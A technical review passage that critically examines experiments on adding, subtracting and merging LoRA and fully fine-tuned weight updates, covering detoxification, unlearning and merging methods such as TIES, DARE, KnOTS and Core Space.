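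KnOTS raises CKA directly, but this does not show that better alignment makes addition work better. It writes each update as $\Delta W_i = U\Sigma V_i^\top$, with $U$ and $\Sigma$ shared by all the tasks, and merges only the matrices $V_i$. *Model Merging with SVD to Tie the Knots* reports much higher CKA between the outputs of these matrices than between those of the original updates. If the merging step is plain addition, however, the result is

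$$U\Sigma(V_1 + V_2)^\top = \Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2,$$

which is exactly the weight change that addition gives without KnOTS. Any benefit from KnOTS must therefore come from combining it with merging methods that do more than add, such as TIES-Merging.

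## Experiments on subtracting, adding and analogy

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues directly tested how updates behave in arithmetic, which measurements of trained weights can only suggest. They tried subtraction, addition and analogy with LoRA and (IA)³, and repeated almost every test with full fine-tuning. They present the full fine-tuning results as a reference point and warn that these are not directly comparable with the others. The experiments show that arithmetic on parameter-efficient updates works, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it works better or worse than with full fine-tuning.

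### Making GPT-2 less toxic

The subtraction test used GPT-2 large, a model that only continues text. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of it on 32,464 highly toxic comments from Civil Comments, a collection of online discussion posts, and then subtracted each update from the original model. They measured toxicity by having each model write 1,000 continuations of "I don't care if this is controversial" and scoring them with Detoxify, an automatic classifier. They measured side effects by computing perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better).

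They tried coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the largest one that raised perplexity by no more than 0.5. The original GPT-2 had a perplexity of 16.44, and 5.8% of its continuations were toxic.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic output after training on toxic comments | 50.2% | 34.3% | 20.5% |
| Perplexity after that training | 16.46 | 17.00 | 17.33 |
| Coefficient used for subtraction | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
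| Toxic output after subtraction | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Perplexity after subtraction | 16.94 | 16.67 | 16.92 |

All three subtractions made the model much less toxic than the original and only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The LoRA result is a clean test of task arithmetic because subtracting a single adapter at full strength involves no cross terms.

The two measures leave some room for doubt. Perplexity on Wikipedia doesn't show whether a model can still discuss contentious subjects. One of the sample continuations from the model with LoRA subtracted turns into a description of an arts festival, so the model may avoid toxicity partly by changing the subject. Detoxify also makes mistakes. In one example from the toxic LoRA model, the writer merely declines to choose between being a progressive and a conservative, yet Detoxify gives the text a toxicity score of 0.96 out of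 1.

### Whether PEFT subtracts better

Zhang and colleagues conclude that both PEFT methods detoxify better than full fine-tuning. LoRA left 1 toxic continuation in 1,000, (IA)³ left 9 and full fine-tuning left 20. Chance in sampling the continuations is unlikely to explain the difference between 1 and 20, but it could more plausibly explain the difference between 9 and 20. The paper gives one result per method, so it is unclear how much these counts would vary between training runs.

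The three toxic models differed in toxicity and in the coefficients used, which makes the comparison hard to interpret but doesn't obviously favour PEFT. Full fine-tuning raised the share of toxic output by 44 points and LoRA by 28.5. If the effect were proportional to the coefficient, half of the full update would account for 22 points, not far below LoRA's figure. The (IA)³ update was weaker still, at about 9 points after scaling, yet subtracting it removed more toxicity than subtracting the full update. This is only a rough check, because effects on a network are not really proportional. A better test would train the three models to the same toxicity and plot toxicity against perplexity over the whole range of coefficients.

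The rule for choosing coefficients was reasonably fair, since it gave full fine-tuning and (IA)³ nearly the same increase in perplexity (0.50 and 0.48). LoRA reached the maximum coefficient of 1 with an increase of only 0.23. It therefore removed more toxicity with less damage, at least as measured by perplexity.

The training setup is a more serious concern. The full model was trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and the PEFT models for ten, and the paper lists only one learning rate for each method. A full update from a shorter run or a lower learning rate might have been easier to subtract. The perplexities on ordinary text are weak evidence for this. Training on toxic comments raised the full model's perplexity by only 0.02, but subtracting half of the same update raised it by 0.50, which can happen when the effect of a weight change is not linear.

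Zhang and colleagues suggest that PEFT subtracts better because it modifies far fewer parameters and so is less likely to disturb unrelated abilities. The (IA)³ results count against this explanation, because (IA)³ trains far fewer parameters than LoRA but did worse on toxicity and used up nearly all of the allowed increase in perplexity. LoRA also changes practically every entry of the matrices it adapts. In these experiments it adapted only the query and value matrices, so its advantage could come from where the change is made rather than from its low rank. Subtracting only the query and value parts of the full fine-tuning update would help separate these two explanations.

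### Adding two adapters

Zhang and colleagues tested addition on T5-base with two related tasks, MNLI and RTE. MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and RTE is a smaller, yes-or-no version of it. The researchers weighted one task's update by $\lambda$ and the other's by $1 - \lambda$. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Model | RTE | MNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
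| Full fine-tuning | Tuned on RTE | 82.7 | 56.3 | 69.5 |
| | Tuned on MNLI | 75.1 | 85.2 | 80.1 |
| | Combined | 78.7 | 85.1 | 81.9 |
| LoRA | Tuned on RTE | 81.2 | 54.7 | 68.0 |
| | Tuned on MNLI | 75.8 | 86.8 | 81.3 |
| | Combined | 78.7 | 86.3 | 82.5 |
| (IA)³ | Tuned on RTE | 81.2 | 54.7 | 68.0 |
| | Tuned on MNLI | 75.1 | 85.8 | 80.4 |
| | Combined | 75.1 | 85.8 | 80.4 |

The combined model gained an average of 1.8 points over the better single model with full fine-tuning, 1.2 with LoRA and none with (IA)³. The range of coefficients included 0 and 1, which each give back one of the original models, so zero is the lowest possible gain if the coefficient is chosen on the same data used to measure the gain. The combined (IA)³ model scored exactly the same as the MNLI model, which suggests that no mixture did better than the MNLI adapter alone.

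The difference between 1.8 and 1.2 is too small to rank full fine-tuning above LoRA. RTE has only 277 validation examples. With full fine-tuning, the combined model answered about ten more of them correctly than the MNLI model did, compared with about eight more with LoRA. LoRA's combined model also had the higher absolute average. The task pair was favourable because training on MNLI already teaches most of what RTE requires, and Zhang and colleagues chose it because an earlier study had found that this pair benefited most from merging.

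A second addition test combined two models of the same task. For each of eight GLUE tasks, Zhang and colleagues drew two sets of 1,000 training examples, one containing most of the examples with a certain label and the other containing few of them. They trained RoBERTa-base on each set and combined the updates. On the six tasks scored by accuracy, the combined model beat the average of the two original models by about 2.0 points with full fine-tuning, 1.6 with LoRA and 2.1 with (IA)³. It beat the better of the two by about 1.0, 0.9 and 1.3 points. So (IA)³, which gained nothing on RTE and MNLI, gained slightly more than the other methods when both updates came from the same task.

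In both tests, Zhang and colleagues added the LoRA factors rather than their products, so the size of the cross terms depends on the adapters' starting values. Using different starting values only slightly reduced the gains in the same-task test, and the combined models still beat the average of their parents. But beating the average is weak evidence that mixing the adapters helps, because a coefficient near 0 or 1 recovers the better parent almost exactly, so a well-chosen coefficient should beat the average anyway.

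### Analogy between review sites

The analogy test resembles the earlier example of rating books. The goal is to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative using labelled Amazon reviews and unlabelled text from both sites. Zhang and colleagues combined the three updates as

$$\lambda\,\tau_{\text{Amazon labels}} + (1-\lambda)\,(\tau_{\text{Yelp text}} - \tau_{\text{Amazon text}}),$$

and also ran the test in the other direction. The table shows accuracy on the new site, in percent, first for the classifier from the other site alone and then for the combination. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

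| Model and new site | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, Yelp | 97.34 → 97.36 | 97.05 → 97.31* | 97.25 → 97.27 |
| T5-base, Amazon | 94.87 → 94.87 | 94.50 → 94.50 | 94.11 → 94.10 |
| T5-small, Yelp | 95.86 → 95.80 | 94.76 → 95.83* | 94.82 → 95.30* |
| T5-small, Amazon | 91.44 → 91.43 | 91.03 → 91.94* | 90.55 → 91.31 |

Analogy improved accuracy in three of four cases with LoRA, one with (IA)³ and none with full fine-tuning. But the LoRA classifiers started from lower accuracy, and on Yelp analogy only brought them to about the level that the fully fine-tuned classifier had reached without it. LoRA ended up ahead of full fine-tuning only with T5-small on Amazon, by half a point. Even there, analogy closed less than half of the gap to a LoRA model trained on labelled Amazon reviews, which scored 95.09%. The classifiers already transferred so well between the two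 sites that analogy had little room to improve them, especially on Yelp.

The coefficient is also hard to interpret for LoRA. Under the paper's definitions, subtracting one adapter from another reverses the sign of $B$ but still adds the two $A$ matrices:

$$(B_1 - B_2)(A_1 + A_2).$$

If both $A$ matrices are close to their shared starting value $A_0$, this is roughly $2(B_1A_0 - B_2A_0)$, or twice the intended difference. A developer repeating the experiment should subtract the products, computing $B_1A_1 - B_2A_2$.

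### Detoxifying an instruction-tuned model

Zhang and colleagues also tried subtraction on Alpaca-LoRA, a version of the language model LLaMA that follows instructions. Subtracting its whole adapter would have removed the ability to follow instructions, so they isolated the toxic part. They continued training the existing adapter $\theta$ on 26,792 instructions paired with toxic replies to get $\theta_{\text{toxic}}$, and then moved the original adapter in the opposite direction:

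$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda(\theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta), \qquad \lambda = 0.4.$$

Toxic replies to 100 toxic instructions fell from 20 to 6, and neither model gave a toxic reply to 100 ordinary instructions. GPT-4's average helpfulness rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 6.85 to 7.13 for toxic instructions and fell from 7.87 to 7.63 for ordinary ones. For ordinary instructions, human judges preferred the new model's reply in 27% of cases and the old model's in 31%, with ties in the rest. A difference of four replies in 100 could easily be chance, and the judges were the researchers themselves. The new model sometimes refused to insult people, which surprised the researchers because the instruction data contained nothing similar.

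This experiment is closer to how a developer might use task vectors today, because it changes one behavior of a model that already has other useful training. But there is no matching experiment with full fine-tuning, so it shows only that subtraction can work with LoRA.

### Averaging language adapters

Bottleneck adapters have no equivalent weight change, but arithmetic on their parameters can still work. Klimaszewski, Andruszkiewicz and Birch (2024), in *No Train but Gain*, tested this with language adapters in two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R. They trained one adapter per language on Wikipedia text, starting each from the same values. With the English language adapter in place, they then trained a second adapter on English examples of a task, such as finding names in text. Replacing the English language adapter with a Spanish one lets the model do the task in Spanish without labelled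 Spanish examples.

Some languages have no adapter. The usual solution is to use the English adapter or one for a related language, such as French for Spanish. Klimaszewski and colleagues instead took a weighted average of both:

$$\tau = \lambda\,\tau_{\text{English}} + (1-\lambda)\,\tau_{\text{French}}.$$

Averaged over the languages, combining the two adapters beat the better single adapter on all three tasks. With XLM-R, it gained up to 3.1 F1 points in finding names and 1.1 in answering questions. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed and wrong answers. Equal weights were close to the best choice in the cases tested.

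The benefit was smaller when the target language already had a good adapter. For question answering, averaging that adapter with a second one added 2.41 points in mBERT and 0.38 in XLM-R. The benefit was largest for languages with little text, especially Assamese, which was not in the base model's training data. A French adapter trained on only 10,000 tokens also performed well after being averaged with the English one, probably because XLM-R already handled French well.

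The lowest cosine similarity between any two of these language vectors was 0.19, so no two were perpendicular. By comparison, Klimaszewski and colleagues report that most pairs of task vectors in Ilharco and colleagues' work had similarities between 0.01 and 0.03. Part of this gap may come from comparing small adapters with full updates. Still, the result shows that updates can combine well without being perpendicular, at least when the goal is to share knowledge between related languages. Keeping two skills separate may be harder.

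How closely two languages are related seems to matter less than one might expect. When Klimaszewski and colleagues combined a Spanish adapter with adapters for five other Romance languages, one at a time, the French one worked best for finding names in Spanish text, though Catalan is closer to Spanish. The French adapter was trained on the most text, which may have included more names. The team tested only weighted averages and left subtraction and analogy for later work.

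### Removing facts from an adapter

Research on unlearning uses subtraction to make a model forget particular facts or texts. This is harder than reducing toxicity because the facts to forget often resemble the facts to keep. In *MAAT*, Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning with LoRA in two newer models, Llama 3.2-3B and Gemma 3-4B. They taught each model a set of facts through a single LoRA adapter, then tried to remove half and keep the other half. A separate language model judged the answers, and a fact counted as forgotten if the reply lacked the correct answer. A model that writes nonsense would score perfectly on forgetting, so the share of facts kept is just as important.

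| Method | Llama: forgotten | Llama: kept | Gemma: forgotten | Gemma: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the whole adapter | 99.8% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 25.0% |
| Further training to raise the error on the unwanted facts | 57.4% | 53.2% | 61.2% | 51.0% |
| Further training only on the facts to keep | 77.4% | 35.2% | 51.4% | 70.4% |
| MAAT | 77.4% | 71.6% | 64.0% | 61.8% |

Subtracting the whole adapter removed the wanted facts along with the unwanted ones. Yagnik and colleagues explain that the adapter contains both. If the subtraction starts from the tuned model, a coefficient of 1 sets the adapter to zero, so the model should lose everything the adapter taught it. A fully fine-tuned task vector trained on the same mixture should have the same problem. The results therefore differ from those with GPT-2 mainly because the toxic adapters were trained only on toxic comments.

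MAAT subtracts only some of the adapter's rank-1 components, each made from one column of $B$ and the matching row of $A$. It measures how strongly the unwanted facts act on each column of $B$, selects the top half of the components and subtracts their columns, scaled by a coefficient $\alpha$:

$$B \leftarrow B - \alpha\,\tau_F,$$

where $\tau_F$ contains the selected columns and zeros elsewhere. MAAT also includes training before and after this step. It first trains the model to get the unwanted facts wrong and deletes some components in the feed-forward layers, and at the end it trains the model to recover the facts that it should keep.

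A smaller experiment on Llama gives some idea of what the subtraction contributes. Without it, the model forgot 43% of the unwanted facts and kept 90% of the others. With it, the model forgot 71% of the unwanted facts but kept only 76% of the others, even though the subtraction targeted selected components. The test had only 100 questions of each kind, and the difference is not entirely due to subtraction, because the version with subtraction also added a term to the final training that keeps the model away from the subtracted direction.

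MAAT's advantage nearly disappeared on TOFU, a standard set of questions about 200 invented authors. On Llama, MAAT forgot 67.5% and kept 46.6%, compared with 67.0% and 45.1% for simply training on the facts to keep. The components MAAT selects may also depend on the training run, because different pairs of $B$ and $A$ can represent the same weight change.

Other methods look for the unwanted part in the weight change itself. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe Ethos, which uses singular vectors to separate general knowledge from harmful content in a task vector and subtracts only the harmful part. They also describe their own method, UNLEARN, which removes any overlap with abilities worth keeping. If $v$ is a direction to remove and the perpendicular directions $u_j$ belong to those abilities, it uses

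$$v' = v - \sum_j \frac{v \cdot u_j}{u_j \cdot u_j}\,u_j.$$

For example, if $v = (1, 1)$ and the only direction to protect is $(1, 0)$, then $v' = (0, 1)$. This protects the other ability but keeps the part of the unwanted ability that overlaps with it, so it works best when the two overlap little.

A model that scores low on the unwanted facts may still retain them. Yagnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little further training restored knowledge that a model had supposedly forgotten, and Lizzo and Heck list resistance to such relearning among the field's open problems.

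### Subtracting again and again

In practice, requests to delete data arrive over time. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, made the small language model Phi-1.5 forget five groups of TOFU authors, one group after another. For each request, they fine-tuned the current model on the data to forget and subtracted the change:

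$$\theta^{t} = \theta^{t-1} - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{ft}}^{t} - \theta^{t-1}).$$

They compared this plain subtraction with their own version, ALKN. The first measure in the table is the overlap between the model's replies about the authors in the latest request and the correct answers. An overlap of about 0.35 counts as adequate forgetting. The second measure, utility, combines several scores on other knowledge. Both run from 0 to 1. Before any unlearning, the overlap was at least 0.96 and utility was 0.52.

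| Request | Overlap, plain subtraction | Utility, plain subtraction | Overlap, ALKN | Utility, ALKN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

One plain subtraction reduced the model's utility only slightly, but five reduced it by more than 40%. Part of the damage accumulates with each subtraction. Wuerkaixi and colleagues also found that each subtraction weakens the model's memory of similar data that later requests will cover. Fine-tuning on that data then starts from a worse fit and makes larger changes to the weights, so subtracting those changes removes more than necessary. The falling overlap under plain subtraction is consistent with this explanation.

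ALKN trains towards less extreme targets when the model has already partly forgotten the data. It also steers the updates for each request towards different weights and lowers the learning rate for weights that earlier requests changed. Without the less extreme targets, final utility fell from 0.45 to 0.34, a larger drop than from removing either of the other two parts.

Plain subtraction still compared well with gradient ascent, which trains the model to make errors on the unwanted data. Gradient ascent ended with a utility of 0.08, even with extra training on the data to keep. It can raise the loss without limit, whereas fine-tuning for a task vector stabilizes because it lowers a loss that cannot go below zero. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove this difference for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network.

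ALKN changes the model's own weights instead of using LoRA, and MAAT uses LoRA but does not compare it with full fine-tuning. Neither study shows whether LoRA's advantage on GPT-2 would hold in a newer model, or whether repeatedly subtracting LoRA updates would do less damage. The cause of decline that Wuerkaixi and colleagues identify is not specific to full fine-tuning, so training and subtracting a new LoRA adapter for each request could lead to the same decline.

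## Experiments on merging several adapters

Zhang and colleagues found that two LoRA adapters combine about as well as two updates from full fine-tuning. Researchers who study merging usually combine six to eight models, and at that number LoRA performs clearly worse than full fine-tuning. Researchers have tried to close the gap with merging methods that do more than add the updates together, or by training the separate models differently, as Tang and colleagues did with L-LoRA. The cause of the gap is hard to isolate because LoRA runs usually differ from full fine-tuning in learning rate, training length and update size as well as in rank.

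### Merging benchmarks

The most common vision benchmark is the set of eight image-classification tasks that Ilharco and colleagues proposed. For language, *Model Merging with SVD to Tie the Knots* uses six datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another. In both cases, researchers fine-tune one model per dataset, merge the models and test the result on each dataset separately. The merged model chooses only among that dataset's labels, so it doesn't have to identify the task.

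The same paper introduced a harder version that pools the labels of the eight image datasets, so the model must choose among 748 different labels for every image. Simply adding the eight LoRA models together put the right label first for 43.6% of images. An ensemble that ran all eight models and took the most confident answer scored 40.7%, probably because some models are confidently wrong about images from unfamiliar datasets.

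Most merging studies report normalized accuracy, which can make poorly trained models look good. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by reporting ordinary accuracy.

### TIES and DARE

TIES-Merging, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses two problems with plain addition. Many small changes add noise, and changes with opposite signs cancel. The method treats every weight separately:

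1. Trim: in each task vector, keep only the largest entries, often the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: at each position, add up the remaining entries from all the tasks. The sign of the total wins.
3. Merge: average the remaining entries that have the winning sign and ignore the others.

The developer then multiplies the result by a scaling coefficient and adds it to the base model. Suppose that three tasks change a weight by 0.05, −0.02 and −0.01, and that all three changes survive trimming. Their total is 0.02, so the merged change is positive even though two of the three changes are negative. Before scaling, it equals 0.05, the only positive one.

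DARE, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2024, sets each entry to zero with probability $p$ and divides the remaining entries by $1 - p$. If $p = 0.9$, an entry of 0.04 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 0.4 otherwise, so its average value is still 0.04. A developer can then add the resulting vectors or first apply the sign step of TIES, a combination known as DARE-TIES.

Both methods set individual matrix entries to zero, which suits LoRA poorly because the entries of a low-rank matrix depend on each other. A 2 × 2 matrix of ones has rank 1, but zeroing one entry raises its rank to 2. Zeroing entries in a LoRA update can therefore add directions that training did not produce.

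### How KnOTS works

KnOTS expresses all the updates in shared coordinates before applying a method such as TIES. For each matrix in the model, the procedure is as follows:

1. Multiply each adapter's factors to get its weight change $\Delta W_i$, and place the $n$ weight changes side by side.
2. Take one singular value decomposition of the resulting wide matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta W_1 & \cdots & \Delta W_n\end{pmatrix} = U\Sigma\begin{pmatrix}V_1^\top & \cdots & V_n^\top\end{pmatrix}.$$

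3. Merge the task-specific parts $V_1, \dots, V_n$ into a single matrix $V$.
4. Rebuild the weight change as $U\Sigma V^\top$ and add it to the base model.

Placed side by side, eight rank-16 updates to a 768 × 768 matrix form a 768 × 6,144 matrix with at most 128 nonzero singular values, so $U$ has 128 columns and each $V_i^\top$ has 128 rows. The scale of each direction is in $\Sigma$, so when KnOTS is combined with TIES, the trimming step finds the small entries of $\Sigma V_i^\top$ and sets the corresponding entries of $V_i^\top$ to zero.

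Unlike plain addition, TIES can give different results in different coordinates, because whether two updates conflict in sign can depend on the choice of axes. Suppose two updates change a pair of weights by (2, 1) and (2, −0.5). Without trimming, TIES finds a conflict in the second position, keeps the larger change and gives (2, 1). Along axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same updates are about (2.1, −0.7) and (1.1, −1.8). No signs conflict there, so TIES takes the plain average, which is (2, 0.25) in the original coordinates.

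Stacking the updates vertically rather than side by side gives shared input directions instead of shared output directions. This lowered the normalized accuracy of KnOTS with TIES from 68.0% to 65.4%.

### Scores with LoRA and full fine-tuning

The table gives average normalized accuracy in percent. The LoRA results come from rank-16 adapters in the attention layers. The last column gives the results of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues for full fine-tuning on the same eight image tasks.

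| Merging method | LoRA, ViT-B/32 | LoRA, ViT-L/14 | LoRA, Llama-3-8B | Full fine-tuning, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 63.7 | 74.4 | 90.2 | 76.5 and 88.8 |
| TIES | 63.7 | 75.2 | 90.0 | |
| DARE-TIES | 63.7 | 74.7 | 90.9 | |
| KnOTS with TIES | 68.0 | 78.2 | 92.9 | |
| KnOTS with DARE-TIES | 63.9 | 75.6 | 91.1 | |

With plain addition, LoRA was about 13 points behind full fine-tuning in the smaller vision model and 14 points behind in the larger one. KnOTS with TIES closed roughly a third of the gap. The Llama scores are much higher, probably because the six language tasks require nearly the same skill.

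The LoRA vision results look worse when the normalized scores are converted to ordinary accuracy. Multiplying the ViT-B/32 scores by the accuracies of the separate models gives an average of about 51% for plain addition and 55% for KnOTS with TIES. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured 48.4% for the unmodified base model and 71.4% after adding eight full updates. If the base model in the KnOTS experiments was about as accurate, adding the eight adapters improved its accuracy by only about 3 to 7 percentage points.

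Some of the separate LoRA models had also learned their tasks poorly. The model for textures scored 58.3%, and the one for SUN397, a set of photographs of places, scored 64.5%. In other experiments, fully fine-tuned models of the same size scored about 79% on both tasks, even after their updates were reduced to rank 128. Merging kept 97.5% of the LoRA model's accuracy on SUN397, but that share is high mostly because the accuracy was low to begin with.

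### Testing the alignment explanation

*Model Merging with SVD to Tie the Knots* attributes the difficulty of merging LoRA adapters to low alignment between their outputs. The paper's method, KnOTS, raises this alignment, and merging improves. But KnOTS does not change the result of plain addition, where LoRA was already far behind full fine-tuning, so it remains unclear why LoRA updates add up badly.

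The improvement was also uneven. Compared with ordinary TIES, KnOTS raised normalized accuracy by 12 points on traffic signs, 12 on handwritten digits and 9 on house numbers. On the other five tasks, it rose or fell by at most 1.5 points. Lack of alignment might matter most for the first three tasks, but a general explanation should also account for the satellite photographs, where merging halved accuracy and KnOTS did not help.

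RegMean, another alignment method, uses data from each task to find transformations that align the models' outputs. It scored 60.9% on ViT-B/32, below plain addition. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since RegMean aligns the models differently.

If the rank limit caused the misalignment, KnOTS should help less as the rank rises. The paper tested this with ranks from 4 to 768, which is full rank for ViT-B/32. KnOTS beat TIES by 6 points at rank 4 (64.6% against 58.6%) and by about 4 points at rank 768, so the rank limit can't be the whole explanation. However, LoRA at rank 768 isn't equivalent to full fine-tuning, because it still trains two factors instead of one matrix and, in these experiments, left the feed-forward layers unchanged. Applying KnOTS to fully fine-tuned models would be a more direct test. If it helped them as much, its benefit would have little to do with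 LoRA.

### Core Space

In *Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space*, Panariello, Marczak and colleagues (2025) merged the same adapters as the KnOTS experiments but in a different set of coordinates, so differences in the results can come only from the merging.

Their method never builds the large matrices until the end. It places the $B$ factors of all the adapters side by side and stacks the $A$ factors on top of each other. A singular value decomposition of each gives two shared sets of perpendicular directions, $U$ for outputs and $V$ for inputs. Each update then becomes a small core matrix,

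$$M_i = (U^\top B_i)(A_i V),$$

and after merging the core matrices into $M$, the weight change is $UMV^\top$. For six rank-16 adapters, each core matrix is 96 × 96, compared with 4,096 × 4,096 for a large matrix in Llama-3-8B. The conversion loses nothing, because $U$ and $V$ contain every direction that any of the adapters uses. On Llama-3-8B, merging with TIES took 8 seconds in Core Space, 72 seconds with the full matrices and 3,000 seconds with KnOTS.

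Two newer methods in the comparison, TSV and Iso-C, were designed for full updates. TSV keeps each update's strongest singular directions and makes them perpendicular across tasks. Iso-C adds the updates and sets all singular values of the sum to their average, so weak directions count as much as strong ones. The table gives normalized accuracy in percent.

| Method | ViT-B/32: full matrices | ViT-B/32: KnOTS | ViT-B/32: Core Space | Llama: full matrices | Llama: KnOTS | Llama: Core Space |
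|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 63.8 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| TIES | 63.7 | 67.7 | 68.6 | 91.1 | 92.5 | 93.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 63.7 | 64.9 | 69.4 | 89.4 | 91.1 | 93.3 |
| TSV | 66.7 | 64.2 | 66.4 | 92.6 | 90.9 | 94.2 |
| Iso-C | 73.6 | 72.0 | 75.9 | 57.1 | 72.5 | 90.3 |

These results make the alignment explanation less convincing. On ViT-B/32, Iso-C with the full matrices and no alignment step beat TIES with KnOTS by about 6 points, and applying KnOTS made Iso-C and TSV slightly worse. Weak directions in the sum seem to contain useful information that plain addition underuses.

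Iso-C failed with the full matrices on Llama. This may be because six rank-16 updates together have at most 96 nonzero singular values. The remaining directions in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix are arbitrary, but Iso-C sets all the singular values to the average, which makes these directions as strong as the trained ones. Core Space avoids this problem because it contains only directions that the adapters use. Horoi and colleagues saw a similar failure when they merged rank-8 adapters in ViT-B/32. Iso-C, a variant of Iso-C and TSV all produced models that did worse than the base model.

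Panariello and colleagues also credit better alignment, reporting that the directions used by different adapters overlap more in Core Space. But Core Space only changes the axes and preserves all lengths and angles, so the updates are no closer together than before. TIES fell from 68.6% to 61.6% with randomly chosen shared directions, but these lose about five-sixths of each adapter's own output directions, which could explain the drop. Randomly rotating the correct directions among themselves would lose nothing, so it would show whether the particular axes matter.

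The best combination, TSV followed by Iso-C in Core Space, reached 76.4% on ViT-B/32, the same level as full fine-tuning with plain addition. This is about 62.5% in ordinary accuracy. Better merging also helps fully fine-tuned models. Horoi and colleagues merged them with Iso-C and reached 84.6% on the same eight tasks.

### Training length

Most merging studies train every vision model for a fixed number of steps, about 2,000. Horoi and colleagues varied this number from 2 to 2,048, for both full fine-tuning and rank-8 LoRA in every linear layer. They tuned the merging coefficients separately for each training length. They also tried a form of early stopping that halves the learning rate whenever accuracy on held-out examples stops improving and ends the run once the rate is negligible. The table gives ordinary accuracy in percent for ViT-B/32, averaged over the eight tasks.

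| Separate models | Before merging | Simple average | Plain addition | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 2,048 steps | 89.9 | 65.9 | 69.8 | 73.8 | 69.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, early stopping | 87.9 | 64.5 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 72.5 |
| LoRA, 2,048 steps | 87.6 | 60.3 | 61.1 | 50.7 | 58.8 |
| LoRA, early stopping | 87.9 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 67.1 | 65.3 |

Long training hurt LoRA most. Early stopping improved plain addition by 7 points and TIES by 16 without reducing the accuracy of the separate models, while KnOTS improved TIES by about 4 points. With plain addition, LoRA was 8.7 points behind full fine-tuning after 2,048 steps. Early stopping cut this gap to 4.6 points, so training length accounts for about half of the original gap in this experiment.

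The two early-stopping rows are the fairest available comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, because the separate models were equally accurate. Merging still worked better with full fine-tuning, except for simple averaging, where LoRA was about one point ahead. Poor learning of the individual tasks therefore can't explain the remaining 4.6-point gap.

The pattern was similar in T5-base, which Horoi and colleagues trained on seven language tasks. Accuracy after plain addition peaked at 256 training steps, at 73.7% with full fine-tuning and 68.5% with LoRA, and fell about four points by 2,048 steps with both methods. Before merging, the fully fine-tuned and LoRA models were again almost equally accurate at 2,048 steps, at about 82%. Here the merged LoRA model trailed the merged fully fine-tuned model by five or six points at both training lengths, so stopping earlier did little to close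 the gap. Longer training also made merging worse in fully fine-tuned T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters.

Horoi and colleagues suggest that late training mostly memorizes unusual examples, and that merging destroys what the model has memorized. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the training examples produced more than half of the total loss. To measure memorization, they trained 40 models per dataset, leaving out different examples each time, and compared confidence on each example between models that had trained on it and models that had not. For hard examples, the difference grew from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048 steps, while for easy ones it never exceeded 0.01. Of the examples that a separate model got right but the merged model got wrong, more than half came from the hardest 30%. But leaving out the hardest examples made merging worse, so some of what the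 models learn from them is useful.

The evidence that longer training makes the updates conflict is weaker. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the share of positions with opposite signs rose only from 7.8% to 8.0%, and the overlap between the largest entries of two updates only from 28.8% to 29.5%. The one large increase was in what Horoi and colleagues call variance, which grew more than sixfold. They define it as the average squared change, so it measures the size of the updates rather than disagreement between them. This growth implies that a typical large entry became about 2.5 times as large.

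Larger updates alone shouldn't make plain addition work worse. If training only made every task vector 2.5 times as long, a coefficient 2.5 times smaller would give the same merged model, and the search for the best coefficient would find it. The damage must come from changes in direction, or from some tasks' vectors growing faster than others, which a single shared coefficient can't correct. These measurements appear to come from full fine-tuning, so they don't explain why merging harms LoRA models more.

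When Horoi and colleagues raised LoRA's rank from 16 to 256, merging accuracy improved at every training length, and the decline from long training became smaller. They also lowered LoRA's scaling constant $\alpha/r$ from 2.8 to 0.7 over this range, so the improvement may not come entirely from the rank.

### Full updates cut down to low rank

Fine-tuning all the weights and then reducing the rank of the update is one way to separate the effect of low rank from that of LoRA training. *Towards Reversible Model Merging for Low-Rank Weights* (Alipour and Amiri, 2025) does this by keeping only the largest singular values of each full update, and compares the result with LoRA at the same ranks, using RoBERTa-base on eight GLUE tasks. The table gives average scores before and after merging with task arithmetic.

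| Rank | LoRA, separate models | LoRA, merged | Truncated full updates, separate models | Truncated full updates, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.7 | 40.6 | 83.8 | 31.7 |
| 32 | 76.5 | 41.1 | 84.5 | 31.7 |
| 64 | 78.3 | 39.8 | 85.1 | 31.7 |
| 128 | 77.7 | 40.2 | 85.3 | 31.7 |

Truncating the separate models from rank 128 to rank 16 lowered their scores by only 1.5 points, which supports the idea that much of a full update's high rank is unimportant for the task. Merging then failed almost completely in both cases. Alipour and Amiri attribute this to the separate treatment of the two factors and to the low rank, which they think leaves less room to avoid interference.

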